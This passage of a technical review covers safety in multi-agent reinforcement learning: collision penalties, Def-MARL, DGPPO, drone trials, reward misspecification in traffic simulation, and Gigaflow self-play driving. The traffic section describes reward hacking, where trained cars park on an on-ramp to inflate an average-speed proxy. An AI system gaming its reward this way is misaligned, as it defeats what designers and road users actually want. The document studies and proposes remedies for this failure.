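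The effort weight is so small that accelerating at the limit of 1 along one axis adds only as much cost as being 0.01 units further from the goal. Swerving by its own width at that limit takes a robot 0.45 seconds and adds about 0.0005 points to the team's cost. The lightest penalty in the Def-MARL tests is 20 times as large for a single unsafe step. Unlike in the late swerve, control effort therefore can't make these robots accept a collision, though delay can. Neither study varied the effort weight.

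BICYCLE is the closest of these tasks to driving. Each robot chooses an acceleration and a steering angle δ, and its heading changes at the rate v·tan δ, where v is its speed. The effort term is the sum of the squared acceleration and the squared steering angle in radians, weighted equally. A long, steady bend therefore adds effort at every step, and there is no extra penalty for swinging the wheels from one side to the other. The wheels can turn up to 84 degrees and move from one extreme to the other in a single step, which no real car can do. The arena has three rectangular obstacles but no lanes, right of way or drivers with other plans.

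Tasks with unassigned goals use a slightly different cost function. For each goal, it counts only the robot with the lowest cost, usually the nearest one. A robot that doesn't have the lowest cost for any goal adds nothing to the team's total, wherever it is and however hard it accelerates.

### Penalty weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5

Zhang and colleagues compare Def-MARL with a version of InforMARL, an existing method for training teams of agents, to which they added a collision penalty. The penalty at each step is a weight times the size of the violation, which they define as the depth of the overlap plus 0.5. Even a slight touch therefore counts as a violation of at least 0.5.

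The equations of motion contain no contact forces, so colliding robots pass through each other. Two robots that meet head-on at their top speed of 1 overlap for about three steps. The table compares the penalty for this overlap with the cost of waiting in TARGET, where a robot one unit from its goal adds 0.0037 points to the team's cost at each step.

| Penalty weight | One unsafe step (points) | Driving through another robot (points) | Wait of equal cost (s) |
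|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6.1 |

Under the lightest collision penalty, a robot scores better by driving through another robot than by waiting more than a quarter of a second for it to pass, but under the heaviest penalty doing so scores worse than waiting for the whole run.

The same weights also determine the collision probability at which driving and staying put score equally. A robot that starts one unit from its goal and drives straight there loses about 0.14 points over the run, while one that stays put loses 0.47. With a collision weight of 0.5, staying put scores better once the chance of driving through another robot exceeds about 44%. With a weight of 0.02 or 0.1, driving scores better even if a collision is certain. An untrained robot that runs into an obstacle and stays there for ten steps loses 2.5 points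 under the heaviest penalty, which lowers the break-even probability to about 13%.

The experiments broadly match these calculations. Policies trained with a weight of 0.02 generally had low costs and frequent violations. Those trained with 0.5 were much safer but had high costs. The performance of each weight varied widely between tasks, and no weight did considerably better than the others across all tasks. Def-MARL came closest to combining low cost with full safety in every task.

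CORRIDOR shows both kinds of failure. With the lightest penalty, the team left one robot behind. With the heaviest, the robots did not pursue the goals and only kept clear of each other and the walls. The shared objective penalizes leaving one robot behind only slightly. If the uncovered goal is 0.2 units from a covered one, the team loses 0.001 points per step, or at most 0.13 over a run.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these outcomes to the penalty changing which behaviour is optimal. This accounts well for the collisions under a light penalty, but poorly for the robots that stayed put. A run without violations incurs no penalty at any weight, so a team that reaches all three goals safely still scores better than one that doesn't move.

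Def-MARL's policy was not perfectly safe in CORRIDOR, where six of 288 robots were unsafe and the average cost was 0.247. If each violation occurred in a separate run and lasted ten steps, the heaviest penalty would raise the average to about 0.4. A team that stays half a unit from its goals incurs about 0.77. Reaching the goals still scores better, so the policies that gave up on reaching them had probably got stuck during training. A caption in the paper gives this some support, since it attributes the behavior only "partly" to the changed cost.

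The sweep tested three weights, each five times the last, on every task. It therefore supports the claim that no single weight suits all the tasks. It is weaker evidence that no weight suits a particular task, because a designer who tuned the penalty for CORRIDOR alone might find a good value between 0.02 and 0.5. The researchers were also comparing their own method with others, though they gave the other methods the same type of neural network and enough training to converge.

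The weights are not comparable between the two studies either. DGPPO defines a violation as the overlap alone, which is at most 0.1 for two robots, without the extra 0.5 that Def-MARL adds. Going by the published formulas, a weight of 0.02 gives a penalty of at most 0.002 points per step in the DGPPO tests, compared with at least 0.01 in the Def-MARL tests.

### Raising the penalty during training

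The DGPPO study tests the rising penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested. Its "Schedule" policy trains with a penalty weight that starts at 0.01 and increases halfway and again three-quarters of the way through training.

In SPREAD, the schedule did better than the fixed penalties and was the strongest of the rival methods. The trade-off remained, however, as the cost rose with the penalty during training and ended well above DGPPO's. In LINE, the schedule produced mostly safe behaviour with five robots but not with seven.

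This is fair evidence that a rising penalty can help and that no single schedule will work everywhere. However, the penalty's weight started from an arbitrary value and rose at fixed times, whether or not the robots had learned to avoid each other, so this isn't a full test of the suggestion.

### Multipliers that can only rise

Training methods that adjust the penalty weight automatically treat it as a Lagrange multiplier λ and update it after each batch of runs:

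λ ← λ + η·(average violation − tolerated violation)

The learning rate η controls how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose the designer tolerates an average violation of 0.1 per run. If the robots average 0.3, the multiplier rises and the policy becomes more cautious. If they average 0.05, the multiplier falls and training again gives more weight to reaching goals.

With a tolerance of zero, the multiplier can never fall. An average violation of 0.05 now raises it, and even perfect safety only leaves it unchanged, because a violation can't be negative. Every mistake during training, including those from random exploration, raises the multiplier permanently. The multiplier also scales the safety part of each policy update, so later mistakes cause larger and larger changes to the network. Zhang and colleagues blame this for the sudden losses of performance that they and others have seen in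 training.

The standard software for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a popular method, avoids the instability by barely adjusting the multiplier. The multiplier's learning rate is 0.0000001, so if violations averaged 1 per run, 100,000 updates would raise it by 0.01. In practice, the multiplier stays at its starting value and acts as a fixed penalty. The researchers tried starting values of 1 and 5. In CORRIDOR, the robots left one teammate behind with a multiplier of 1 and abandoned the goals with a multiplier of 5.

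The Def-MARL and DGPPO studies then increased the learning rate to the lowest value at which safety had some effect on training, which was 0.003 for Def-MARL and 0.1 for DGPPO. In the DGPPO tests, the cost and the safety rate fluctuated sharply during training. In the Def-MARL tests, this version performed worst of all in the three-robot tasks.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the sum of all violations with the worst value over the run, which is negative when the whole run is safe. The formula then allowed the multiplier to fall, but it kept rising in TARGET. At a learning rate of 0.1 the final policy was unsafe, and at 0.2 and 0.3 training was unstable and the cost was much higher than Def-MARL's. A multiplier that can only rise is therefore probably not the only cause of these problems.

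### Def-MARL's cost limit

Def-MARL has no weight that trades safety against cost. It uses a standard rewriting of a constrained problem, the *epigraph form*, which introduces a limit z on the total cost and makes that limit as low as possible:

minimise z, subject to h(π) ≤ 0 and J(π) ≤ z

J(π) is the total cost of policy π, and h(π) is its worst safety violation at any time, which is negative if the policy is always safe. Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of h(π) and J(π) − z is at most zero. Training can therefore fix z and look for the policy that makes this number as small as possible:

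max{h(π), J(π) − z}

Suppose the robots can choose among three policies. The fast one has a cost of 0.10 but collides, with a violation of 0.6. The safe one has a cost of 0.12 and the parked one has a cost of 0.47, both with a violation of −0.5.

| Cost limit z | Fast | Safe | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

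The policy with the lowest score in each row is best. When the limit is impossibly low, the scores depend only on cost, so the colliding policy is best. A very high limit makes them depend only on safety, and the parked policy scores as well as the safe one. The safe policy scores zero or less at a limit of 0.12, the lowest at which any policy does.

Def-MARL trains one network for all values of the limit z by giving it z as an input and drawing a random z at the start of each run. The limit falls by the cost the robots incur, so a team that starts with a limit of 0.12 and incurs 0.02 in its first few steps has 0.10 left. A second network learns to predict each robot's worst future violation. During a run, each robot searches for the lowest z at which this second network predicts no violation and acts on that value. Because z is subtracted from the cost and doesn't multiply anything, the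 size of the training updates doesn't grow with z.

In theory, the robots should share their values of z and all use the highest. Zhang and colleagues turned this sharing off in the main tests and found that this made little difference. In TARGET, the safety rate was 97.9% without sharing and 96.9% with it, a gap of three robots out of 288.

The method still has settings that matter. The most important is a safety margin, which compensates for errors in the predicted violation. With a margin of zero, a robot accepts any z at which it predicts no violation. With a larger margin, it requires the prediction to be further below zero. In LINE, Zhang and colleagues measured its effect directly:

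| Safety margin | Safety rate (%) | Unsafe robots out of 288 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 19 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5 | 10 | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6 | 4 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0.127 |

Raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 eliminated every violation but increased the cost by a quarter, so the designer still has to trade safety against cost. However, the robots kept doing their task at every setting, unlike the policies in CORRIDOR that stopped doing theirs. The main tests used a margin of 0.4, which accounts for some of the remaining violations. Zero violations among 288 robots is also consistent with a true violation rate of about 1%, even if the robots are treated as independent.

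The range from which training draws z also affects the results. The researchers set its upper end from the weights in the cost function, by estimating the total cost for robots that start as far from their goals as possible, never reach them and use maximum effort throughout. In SPREAD, halving this value or raising it by half changed little. Cutting it to a quarter lowered the safety rate from 99% to 93.8%, and doubling it raised the cost from 0.162 to 0.228. For two tasks with simulated running robots, where no such formula was available, they trained policies without any safety constraint and doubled the highest cost that occurred. Def-MARL therefore needs less tuning than a collision penalty, but the paper's claim to use constant settings everywhere is slightly overstated.

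### DGPPO's learned barrier

Like a safety filter, DGPPO uses a control barrier function, but it learns the safety margin and the policy together by trial and error. It therefore doesn't need a hand-written margin, a model of how the robots move, or a controller that already reaches the goal.

The margin at any moment is the smallest clearance the robot will have from then on if it keeps following its current policy. A robot 0.3 units from a wall and moving towards it at 1 unit per second needs at least 0.5 units to stop if it can brake at no more than 1 unit per second squared. Its margin is therefore already negative, although a margin based only on its current distance would be positive.

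This definition gives a valid barrier function almost automatically. The smallest clearance from the next step onwards can't be lower than the smallest clearance from now onwards, because the first period lies within the second. The margin therefore never shrinks while the robot follows the policy that defines it. The policy keeps changing during training, so DGPPO also limits how fast the margin may shrink in each step:

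next margin ≥ (1 − a) × current margin

The researchers set the barrier rate a to 0.3, so the robot may lose at most 30% of its margin per step. With a = 0, the margin may never shrink, so a robot can't move from a safe place to a slightly less safe one. With a = 1.2, a robot with a margin of 0.10 may go to −0.02 in one step, which is a violation. In SPREAD, a rate of 0 produced timid behaviour with a high cost, and a rate of 1.2 produced an unsafe policy. The other rates tested, all between 0 and 1, made no significant difference. This wide usable range makes the barrier rate much easier to choose than a collision penalty.

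An ordinary penalty adds the safety and cost signals together at every step, whereas DGPPO uses only one of them, depending on whether the robot's action satisfies the margin rule. If it does, training adjusts the policy to lower the cost. If not, training ignores the cost and adjusts the policy only to reduce the violation. This is meant to keep the pursuit of the goal from undoing a safety correction. The method approximates a *projection* of the cost gradient, which removes the part of a cost-reducing change that would affect safety.

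The approximation would be exact if changing the policy in one situation had no effect on any other. This isn't true of neural networks, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it. They show that the alternatives do worse in TRANSPORT2, a task in which robots inside a square package must push it to a goal without hitting each other or letting the package hit an obstacle. If training ignored the cost whenever any robot broke the rule anywhere, the policy was safe but performed poorly because it rarely had a chance to improve. If training required only that the rule hold on average, the policy was unsafe because safe steps could offset unsafe ones.

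Replacing the learned margin with the current distance lowered the safety rate in TRANSPORT2 by about 15%. Removing the barrier and penalising only actual violations was even worse.

DGPPO also has a weight, which multiplies its safety corrections. The weight starts at 1, rises to 2 halfway through training, and rises to 4 at the three-quarter mark. A fixed weight of 1 gave a lower safety rate in SPREAD, and higher fixed weights slowed training. But the final cost was the same for every weight from 1 to 6, whereas changing the collision penalty changed the final cost of the other methods.

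DGPPO needs twice as much simulated experience as its rivals because it runs the policy twice, once with random exploration to learn about costs and once without it to learn the margin. In one task, the researchers gave three rival methods twice as much data. Some versions improved and others got worse, but DGPPO still did best.

### Tests on small drones

Zhang and colleagues also tested Def-MARL on Crazyflies, quadcopters small enough to fit in a hand. A laptop received each drone's position from a tracking system and calculated that drone's accelerations. To imitate independent drones, the laptop gave each drone's policy only the information that drone could have sensed or received.

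Three drones first had to fly through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, from 16 different starting positions. Def-MARL succeeded every time, with the drones going through one by one. A central planner with the same cost function used *model predictive control*, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the drones. It never succeeded, because it sent only the drone nearest to the goals and left the others behind, much as the team with the lightest penalty did in simulation. When the researchers assigned each drone a goal, the central planner succeeded in 14 of 16 runs.

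The researchers also tested a version with assigned goals in which each drone planned for itself and assumed that the others would keep their current velocity. It succeeded in 10 runs. In some of the failures, drones came too close to each other, and the planner then could not find an acceptable way to continue. The drones did not collide, because the researchers had set the safety distance wider than the drones.

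In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without coming too close to it. Def-MARL lost sight of the target for 86 time steps on average, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for the separate planners. Def-MARL and the central planner were safe in all 16 runs, while the separate planners were safe in seven. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine corridor runs with seven drones.

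These results show that a policy trained in a simulator without noise or delays can work on real machines, at least indoors with precise tracking. With 16 successes in 16 trials, the true failure rate could still be up to 17%. The trials also provide little evidence about collision penalties, because the researchers didn't fly any of the policies trained with them. The central planner used the same cost function as Def-MARL, so its failures came from its search method.

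### Larger teams and remaining violations

Training took place with small teams. The Def-MARL researchers went up to 16 robots before running out of memory on their graphics card, and the DGPPO researchers mostly used between three and seven. Both then took a policy trained with eight robots in TARGET and tested it on up to 512, in an arena enlarged to keep the robots equally spread out. With 512 robots, the safety rate was 99.5% for Def-MARL and 98.5% for DGPPO. (The Def-MARL paper also reports negative costs for these tests, which its formula can't produce, so the cost figures are hard to interpret.)

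A high safety rate per robot can still mean frequent violations in a large team. At 98.5%, about eight of the 512 robots are unsafe in each run. Short runs can also make violations seem rare. In the three-robot LINE task, four of 288 robots violated safety during 3.84 seconds of observation each, or one violator per 4.6 minutes of robot time. These violations are brief overlaps in a crowded arena rather than road crashes, but the rate is far too high for any vehicle that carries people.

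Keeping the density constant also avoids testing the robots in denser crowds, and Zhang and colleagues say that DGPPO can't handle crowds much denser than those it was trained on. Neither study includes robots that follow a different policy, and Def-MARL does not yet account for noise, disturbances or communication delays, according to its paper. The robots can immediately accelerate in any direction, except in BICYCLE and a few tasks in more detailed physics simulators.

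### A multiplier calculated at each moment

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore criticise both methods in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*. They argue that DGPPO still depends on a hand-picked schedule of weights and tends to be too cautious in dense surroundings. They also argue that Def-MARL balances safety and progress only indirectly, through z, so its robots may respond too slowly when conditions around them change.

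The alternative, HJB-GNN, brings back the Lagrange multiplier but calculates a new one for each robot at every moment. The objective has the linear-quadratic form, with an effort weight R, and a learned barrier function is the constraint. The method first computes the action the robot would take if only the goal and effort mattered. If that action satisfies the barrier constraint, the multiplier is zero. Otherwise, the multiplier is just large enough to make the action satisfy the constraint.

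Suppose a robot controls its speed directly and would otherwise approach an obstacle at 1 m/s, but the barrier allows only 0.4 m/s. The formula gives a multiplier of 2R × 0.6, which slows the robot to exactly 0.4 m/s. Once the obstacle is far enough away for the barrier to allow 1 m/s, the multiplier drops back to zero. Past mistakes don't accumulate in the multiplier, so it avoids the problem that destabilised MAPPO-Lagrangian. The effort weight affects the multiplier's size because the more effort-weighted performance a robot gives up to stay safe, the larger the multiplier it needs.

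Wang and colleagues' derivation leaves a weakness in this formula unresolved. The goal term depends only on the robot's own distance from its goal, not on its neighbours, so the formula gives the same action as a safety filter that starts from the best goal-seeking action and weights deviations by effort. Two robots that meet head-on could still deadlock if the barrier pushes them only along the line between them.

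Wang and colleagues nevertheless report far fewer deadlocks and collisions in practice. They trained their policy with eight robots and ran it with up to thousands. They also flew eight Crazyflie drones that swapped places among fixed and moving obstacles. They emphasise their improvement over an older method that filters a predefined controller, but that method is easier to beat than Def-MARL or DGPPO.

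## Traffic experiments with a deliberately wrong reward

The collision-penalty tests on small robot teams varied one weight but had no standard for the right balance of safety and speed. In another kind of experiment, researchers set that standard in advance by writing a *true reward*, which represents what the designer wants. They also write a proxy reward with a known error, train a policy on the proxy alone, and then score its driving with both rewards.

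Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested deliberately wrong rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), and later researchers have reused their tasks. In one task, set in the traffic simulator Flow, cars on an on-ramp have to merge onto a highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars and a learned policy controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes.

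### Three planted errors

Pan and colleagues deliberately misspecified the reward in three ways. They gave acceleration too little weight relative to commute time, replaced commute time with average speed, and measured speed over only part of the road.

The experiments used average speed as a substitute for travel time, since faster traffic usually shortens trips. The controlled car merged when its policy network was small, but with larger networks it stopped on the ramp and stayed there, blocking the cars behind it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, and Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trained their own policies on average speed and also got a blocked ramp. They used the same simulator, so their results confirm that the blockage is repeatable there, but not that it would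 occur on other roads.

Blocking the ramp works because merging slows the other cars. In an account of traffic benchmarks, the robotics site Robohub describes how an aggressive merge sends a shockwave along the highway that lowers the average speed of the whole system. Suppose 45 cars are on the highway and five are on the ramp. If the five merge, all 50 slow to 24 m/s, but if they stay on the ramp, the 45 continue at 30 m/s.

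| | Average speed, all cars (m/s) | Average speed, highway only (m/s) | Mean time to cover 600 m (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp cars merge | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Ramp blocked for five minutes | 27 | 30 | at least 48 |

The last figure keeps rising while the ramp cars wait, and after an hour it is at least 378 seconds. The average speed stays at 27 m/s.

Each additional car in the queue adds a zero to the average, which lowers it. With 12 cars waiting, blocking the ramp scores worse than letting the original five merge. Measuring only the highway removes this limit, because the queue no longer counts.

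Reweighting does not help. Multiplying average speed by any positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, and penalizing acceleration makes the problem worse, because a car parked on the ramp does not accelerate and highway cars no longer have to brake for it. A designer who raised the effort weight to fix jerky merging would therefore increase the incentive to block the ramp.

### A wrong weight on acceleration

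A mis-set weight does a different kind of damage, which the one-variable speed controller from linear-quadratic control makes easy to calculate. The car starts 1 m/s away from its desired speed and accelerates at k times the remaining error. The squared error then adds up to 1/(2k) over the whole manoeuvre and the squared acceleration to k/2, so the cost is

J = ½(1/k + r·k)

Let the true effort weight r be 1, and suppose the designer sets it to 0.01 by mistake.

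| Response k (per second) | Proxy cost (r = 0.01) | True cost (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.05 |

Training that starts from a sluggish controller at k = 0.2 improves both costs until k = 1, so a weaker optimiser that stalled there would have produced the ideal driver. Past that point, each further improvement in the proxy makes the true cost worse, and the controller that is best under the proxy has about twice the true cost of the untrained one.

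However, the damage from a wrong weight is limited. If the weight is wrong by a factor of m, the true cost at the proxy's optimum is ½(√m + 1/√m) times the best possible, which is 1.74 for a factor of 10 and 5.05 for a factor of 100. The damage also builds up gradually, so a tester who watched the car accelerate harder with each round of training would have some warning. On the blocked ramp, by contrast, the loss grows with every minute the ramp stays closed, and there is no gradual change to warn a tester because a car either merges or doesn't.

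As in the late swerve, a collision penalty that is slightly too low fails gradually if it grows with the overlap and all at once if it is flat. Whether the effect of a wrong weight appears gradually therefore depends on the shape of the reward term as well as the size of the error.

### Stronger optimisation

Pan and colleagues varied the learner's capability by changing the size of the policy network, the length of training, how finely the policy could choose its actions, and how much noise there was in its observations. More capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, the behaviour changed qualitatively at a threshold and the true reward dropped sharply. The researchers call these thresholds *phase transitions*.

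This is a problem for designers who tune a reward on shorter runs than the final one, as Knox and colleagues suspect many do. If the small or briefly trained policy merges properly but the large one parks on the ramp, the designer has no reason to distrust the reward during the trials. Pan and colleagues propose research on detectors that flag aberrant policies, since tracking performance trends may not be enough.

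This does not mean that weak training is a safety measure. In the speed example, the sluggish controller at k = 0.2 has the same true cost as the overly aggressive one at k = 5. To stop training at the right point, a designer would need to know the true cost, and a designer who could measure it throughout training could train on it instead.

Because the researchers chose the error themselves and kept the rest of the task fixed, these experiments are good evidence that the error caused the bad driving, but they don't show how often designers make such errors. The audit of published rewards by Knox and colleagues is better evidence of that, though it covers only a handful of papers. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned their training settings to make sure the policy would exploit the proxy when nothing restrained it, which is sensible for testing a remedy but makes the failure look more certain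 than it might be elsewhere. The researchers also invented the true reward in these tests. It measures mean commute time and ignores collisions, so a policy that scores well on it is not necessarily safe.

### When a good proxy stops being one

Average speed is a reasonable proxy reward in ordinary traffic, because drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this observation using a *base policy*, an existing way of driving, and record the situations and actions it produces. A reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward across those records is r, where r is above zero. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

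In this definition, the base policy rules out proxies that were never any good, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and sets the standard that the trained policy has to meet. A wrong weight therefore does not necessarily lead to reward hacking. If the base policy is the sluggish controller at k = 0.2, an effort weight that is 10 times too low still produces a better driver than the base policy, and the result counts as hacking only when the weight is more than 25 times too low.

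An older definition, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, requires that a proxy never be misleading. Only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets this requirement, so almost every driving reward would fail it.

### Staying close to human driving

If the correlation holds only in familiar situations, the policy should be discouraged from leaving them. This is *regularisation*: subtracting a penalty for behaving differently from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

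true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. It is the sum, over all pairs of situation and action, of the squared change in frequency divided by the original frequency.

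If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward has improved by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound drops to −0.25, so the proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

Dividing by the original frequency makes the penalty larger for time spent in situations that were originally rare. If human drivers spend one step in 1,000 stopped on the ramp and the blocking policy spends half its steps there, χ² is about 250. If humans spend only one step in 100,000 stopped there, χ² is about 25,000, and the penalty, which uses the square root, is ten times as large. The more common KL divergence, which many developers use to keep language models close to their original behaviour, rises only from 2.8 to 5.1.

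Neither frequency is known for a large problem, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's steps from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate the ratio between the two frequencies, and subtract a corresponding amount from the reward at each step. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

The base policy for the traffic task was a network trained to copy a standard model of human driving. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs, using the best setting for each kind of regularisation. Values closer to zero are better.

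| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed, no regularisation | −57.38 |
| Copy of human driving | −2.28 |
| Average speed, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Average speed, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without regularisation, the policy did 25 times as badly as the human model it started from. With the χ² penalty, training on the same wrong reward closed about 84% of the gap between the human model and the policy trained on the true reward. The KL penalty, which compares only the actions chosen in each situation, still closed 70%. In theory, comparing actions alone can miss small changes that add up to very different situations, as happened in a test with simulated diabetes patients. The simpler comparison may have done nearly as well in traffic because a car parked on a ramp is doing something a human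 driver wouldn't do at every step.

### The weight on the regulariser

Regularisation adds one more weight for the designer to set. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven values of it for the χ² penalty. The five largest gave these results:

| Regularisation weight | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
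| 0.0001 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 | 0.29 |

Doubling the weight from 0.00001 to 0.00002 turns a blocked ramp into one that mostly works. The large spread at 0.00002 is consistent with three runs merging properly and two blocking the ramp. At higher weights, the policy moves back towards ordinary human driving, so setting the weight too high is a much smaller mistake than setting it too low.

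The researchers chose the best weight using the true reward, which a designer would not have during training. But the theory also suggests a weight, equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). In the traffic task, that standard deviation is 0.0002, so any correlation r below about 0.98 gives a weight between 0.00004 and 0.0002. All three weights tested in that range beat the human model. Estimating r requires measuring the true reward on ordinary driving, which is feasible for commute times.

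Collisions are a harder case. Suppose everything in the true reward except collisions has a variance of 1 per step, and the base policy crashes once in a million steps and loses 100 points each time. The crashes then add only 0.01 to the variance, so a proxy with no collision penalty has a correlation of 0.995 with the true reward. In principle, the χ² penalty still compensates for the missing collision penalty. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 steps loses about 0.01 standard deviations of true reward, and the regulariser subtracts about the same amount. In practice, the second network would have to learn how rare crashes are from examples, and a batch of 40,000 steps, the size used for the traffic task, would usually contain no crashes by the base policy.

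Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and their weights. That seems right for commute times but is less convincing for collisions, because "do not hit anything" is easier to state than the correct penalty, and records of safe driving contain little information about how large that penalty should be.

The base policy also limits what the car can learn, because the bound does not cover policies that visit situations the base policy never visits, even if those situations are an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some problems no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero, although better policies exist. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also studies correlated proxies, using robust optimisation, a family of methods that look for the solution with the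 best worst-case outcome.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct the proxy reward itself, using a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. They train a policy on the proxy, pair its runs with runs from a reference policy, and have a judge choose the preferred run in each pair. A network then learns a correction to add to the proxy so that the preferred runs score higher.

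Suppose the proxy reward, average speed, gives 12 points to a run with a blocked ramp and 10 to a run with normal merging, but the judge prefers normal merging. The correction could raise the normal-merging score or lower the blocked-ramp score. The method favours lowering the blocked-ramp score, on the assumption that proxies usually go wrong by overrating something bad. It also favours leaving the proxy unchanged where it already agrees with the judge. Both preferences weaken as training goes on, in case the assumption is wrong.

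On the traffic task, the repaired reward produced better driving than the reference policy, which copied a few demonstrations of human driving. The method also did better than regularising the original proxy towards that policy. But traffic was the only one of the four tasks in which it never beat every rival by a statistically significant margin. After two rounds of corrections, it only matched a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. Starting from average speed may therefore have helped little, though a modest advantage would be hard to detect with three training runs per method.

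The researchers generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, rather than asking people to judge the runs. Each preference was between whole runs of 300 steps. A person watching the same traffic might notice the smooth highway before the queue on the ramp, which is how average speed came to look like a good proxy.

The repaired traffic reward passed one test of stronger optimisation. When the researchers trained policies on it for longer than during the repair, the true reward stayed the same or improved. In the diabetes task, the same extra training eventually made the results worse.

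## Self-play driving simulators with randomised penalties

Each of the highway-merging policies trained on a single set of reward weights. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained each driving policy on a range of weights. They use *self-play*, in which copies of the same policy control all the vehicles in a scene, and they draw a different set of weights for each copy. Each copy receives its own reward weights as an input, so the policy can learn to drive cautiously when the collision weight is high and carelessly when it is low. This method, called *reward conditioning*, lets an engineer choose the weights after training.

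### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. It runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors, and uses no human driving data.

An agent gets 1 point for reaching its destination and 1 point for each of up to three waypoints on the way. If it hits something at v metres per second, it loses

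α + 0.1v

where α is a weight between 0 and 3, drawn afresh for each agent in each run. A crash at 10 m/s therefore costs between 1 and 4 goals. Running a red light costs up to 1 point.

The effort term consists of three flat penalties of up to 0.1 points each. In every 0.3-second step, the agent receives one for speeding up or braking at more than 3 m/s², one for cornering at more than 3 m/s² and one for exceeding a limit on jerk, so it can lose up to 0.3 points per step. Driving within all three limits incurs no effort penalty, and braking at 5 m/s² incurs the same penalty as braking at 3.1 m/s².

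Gigaflow's rewards for ordinary driving are very small. An agent gets 0.0025 points for each second it moves in the right direction, or 0.9 points over a six-minute run. In the seven audited rewards that favoured a crash over staying parked, similar terms outweighed the collision penalty many times over. Gigaflow also has a small time penalty, but the designers switch it off while a vehicle is stationary, so an agent does not lose points directly by waiting.

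Waiting still lowers an agent's return indirectly, because the objective discounts later rewards by 0.1% per step. A ten-second wait lowers the value of every later goal by about 3%, and a five-minute wait would lower it by 63%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore capped red lights at ten seconds in training, so that an agent with a high red-light weight would never gain by running a light. They report that the policy also waits at the much longer lights it sometimes meets in tests.

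Agents can see the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their goals or weights. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. To score well, a policy has to leave room for vehicles whose behaviour it can't fully predict.

### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested one trained policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars, without training it on any of the three. The table compares the policy with the best earlier system they list. For CARLA, the earlier system's results come from the researchers' own re-runs.

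| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Some of these leads are small, and the earlier system's LAV score varied by 9 points between runs. The researchers devised the Waymax score and reviewed the failures themselves. They judged that only five of the policy's 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes were both avoidable and its fault. All the tests gave the policy the positions of other road users directly, so it never had to detect them in camera images.

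In a separate long-distance test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. The comparison favours the policy because it shared the road only with 49 copies of itself, all set to drive cautiously. The researchers had also removed random errors in vehicle control and made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on each side to the others.

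### Why small penalties were enough

By the earlier hand checks, Gigaflow's penalties look far too low. At the highest collision weight, an agent with a single goal scores 1 for arriving and −4 for crashing at 10 m/s on the way, so driving has a higher expected score than staying parked until the chance of a crash reaches 20%. With four goals and a crash after the second, that threshold rises to 67%. It was 3.8% for LeTS-Drive, which has the strictest reward in the audit.

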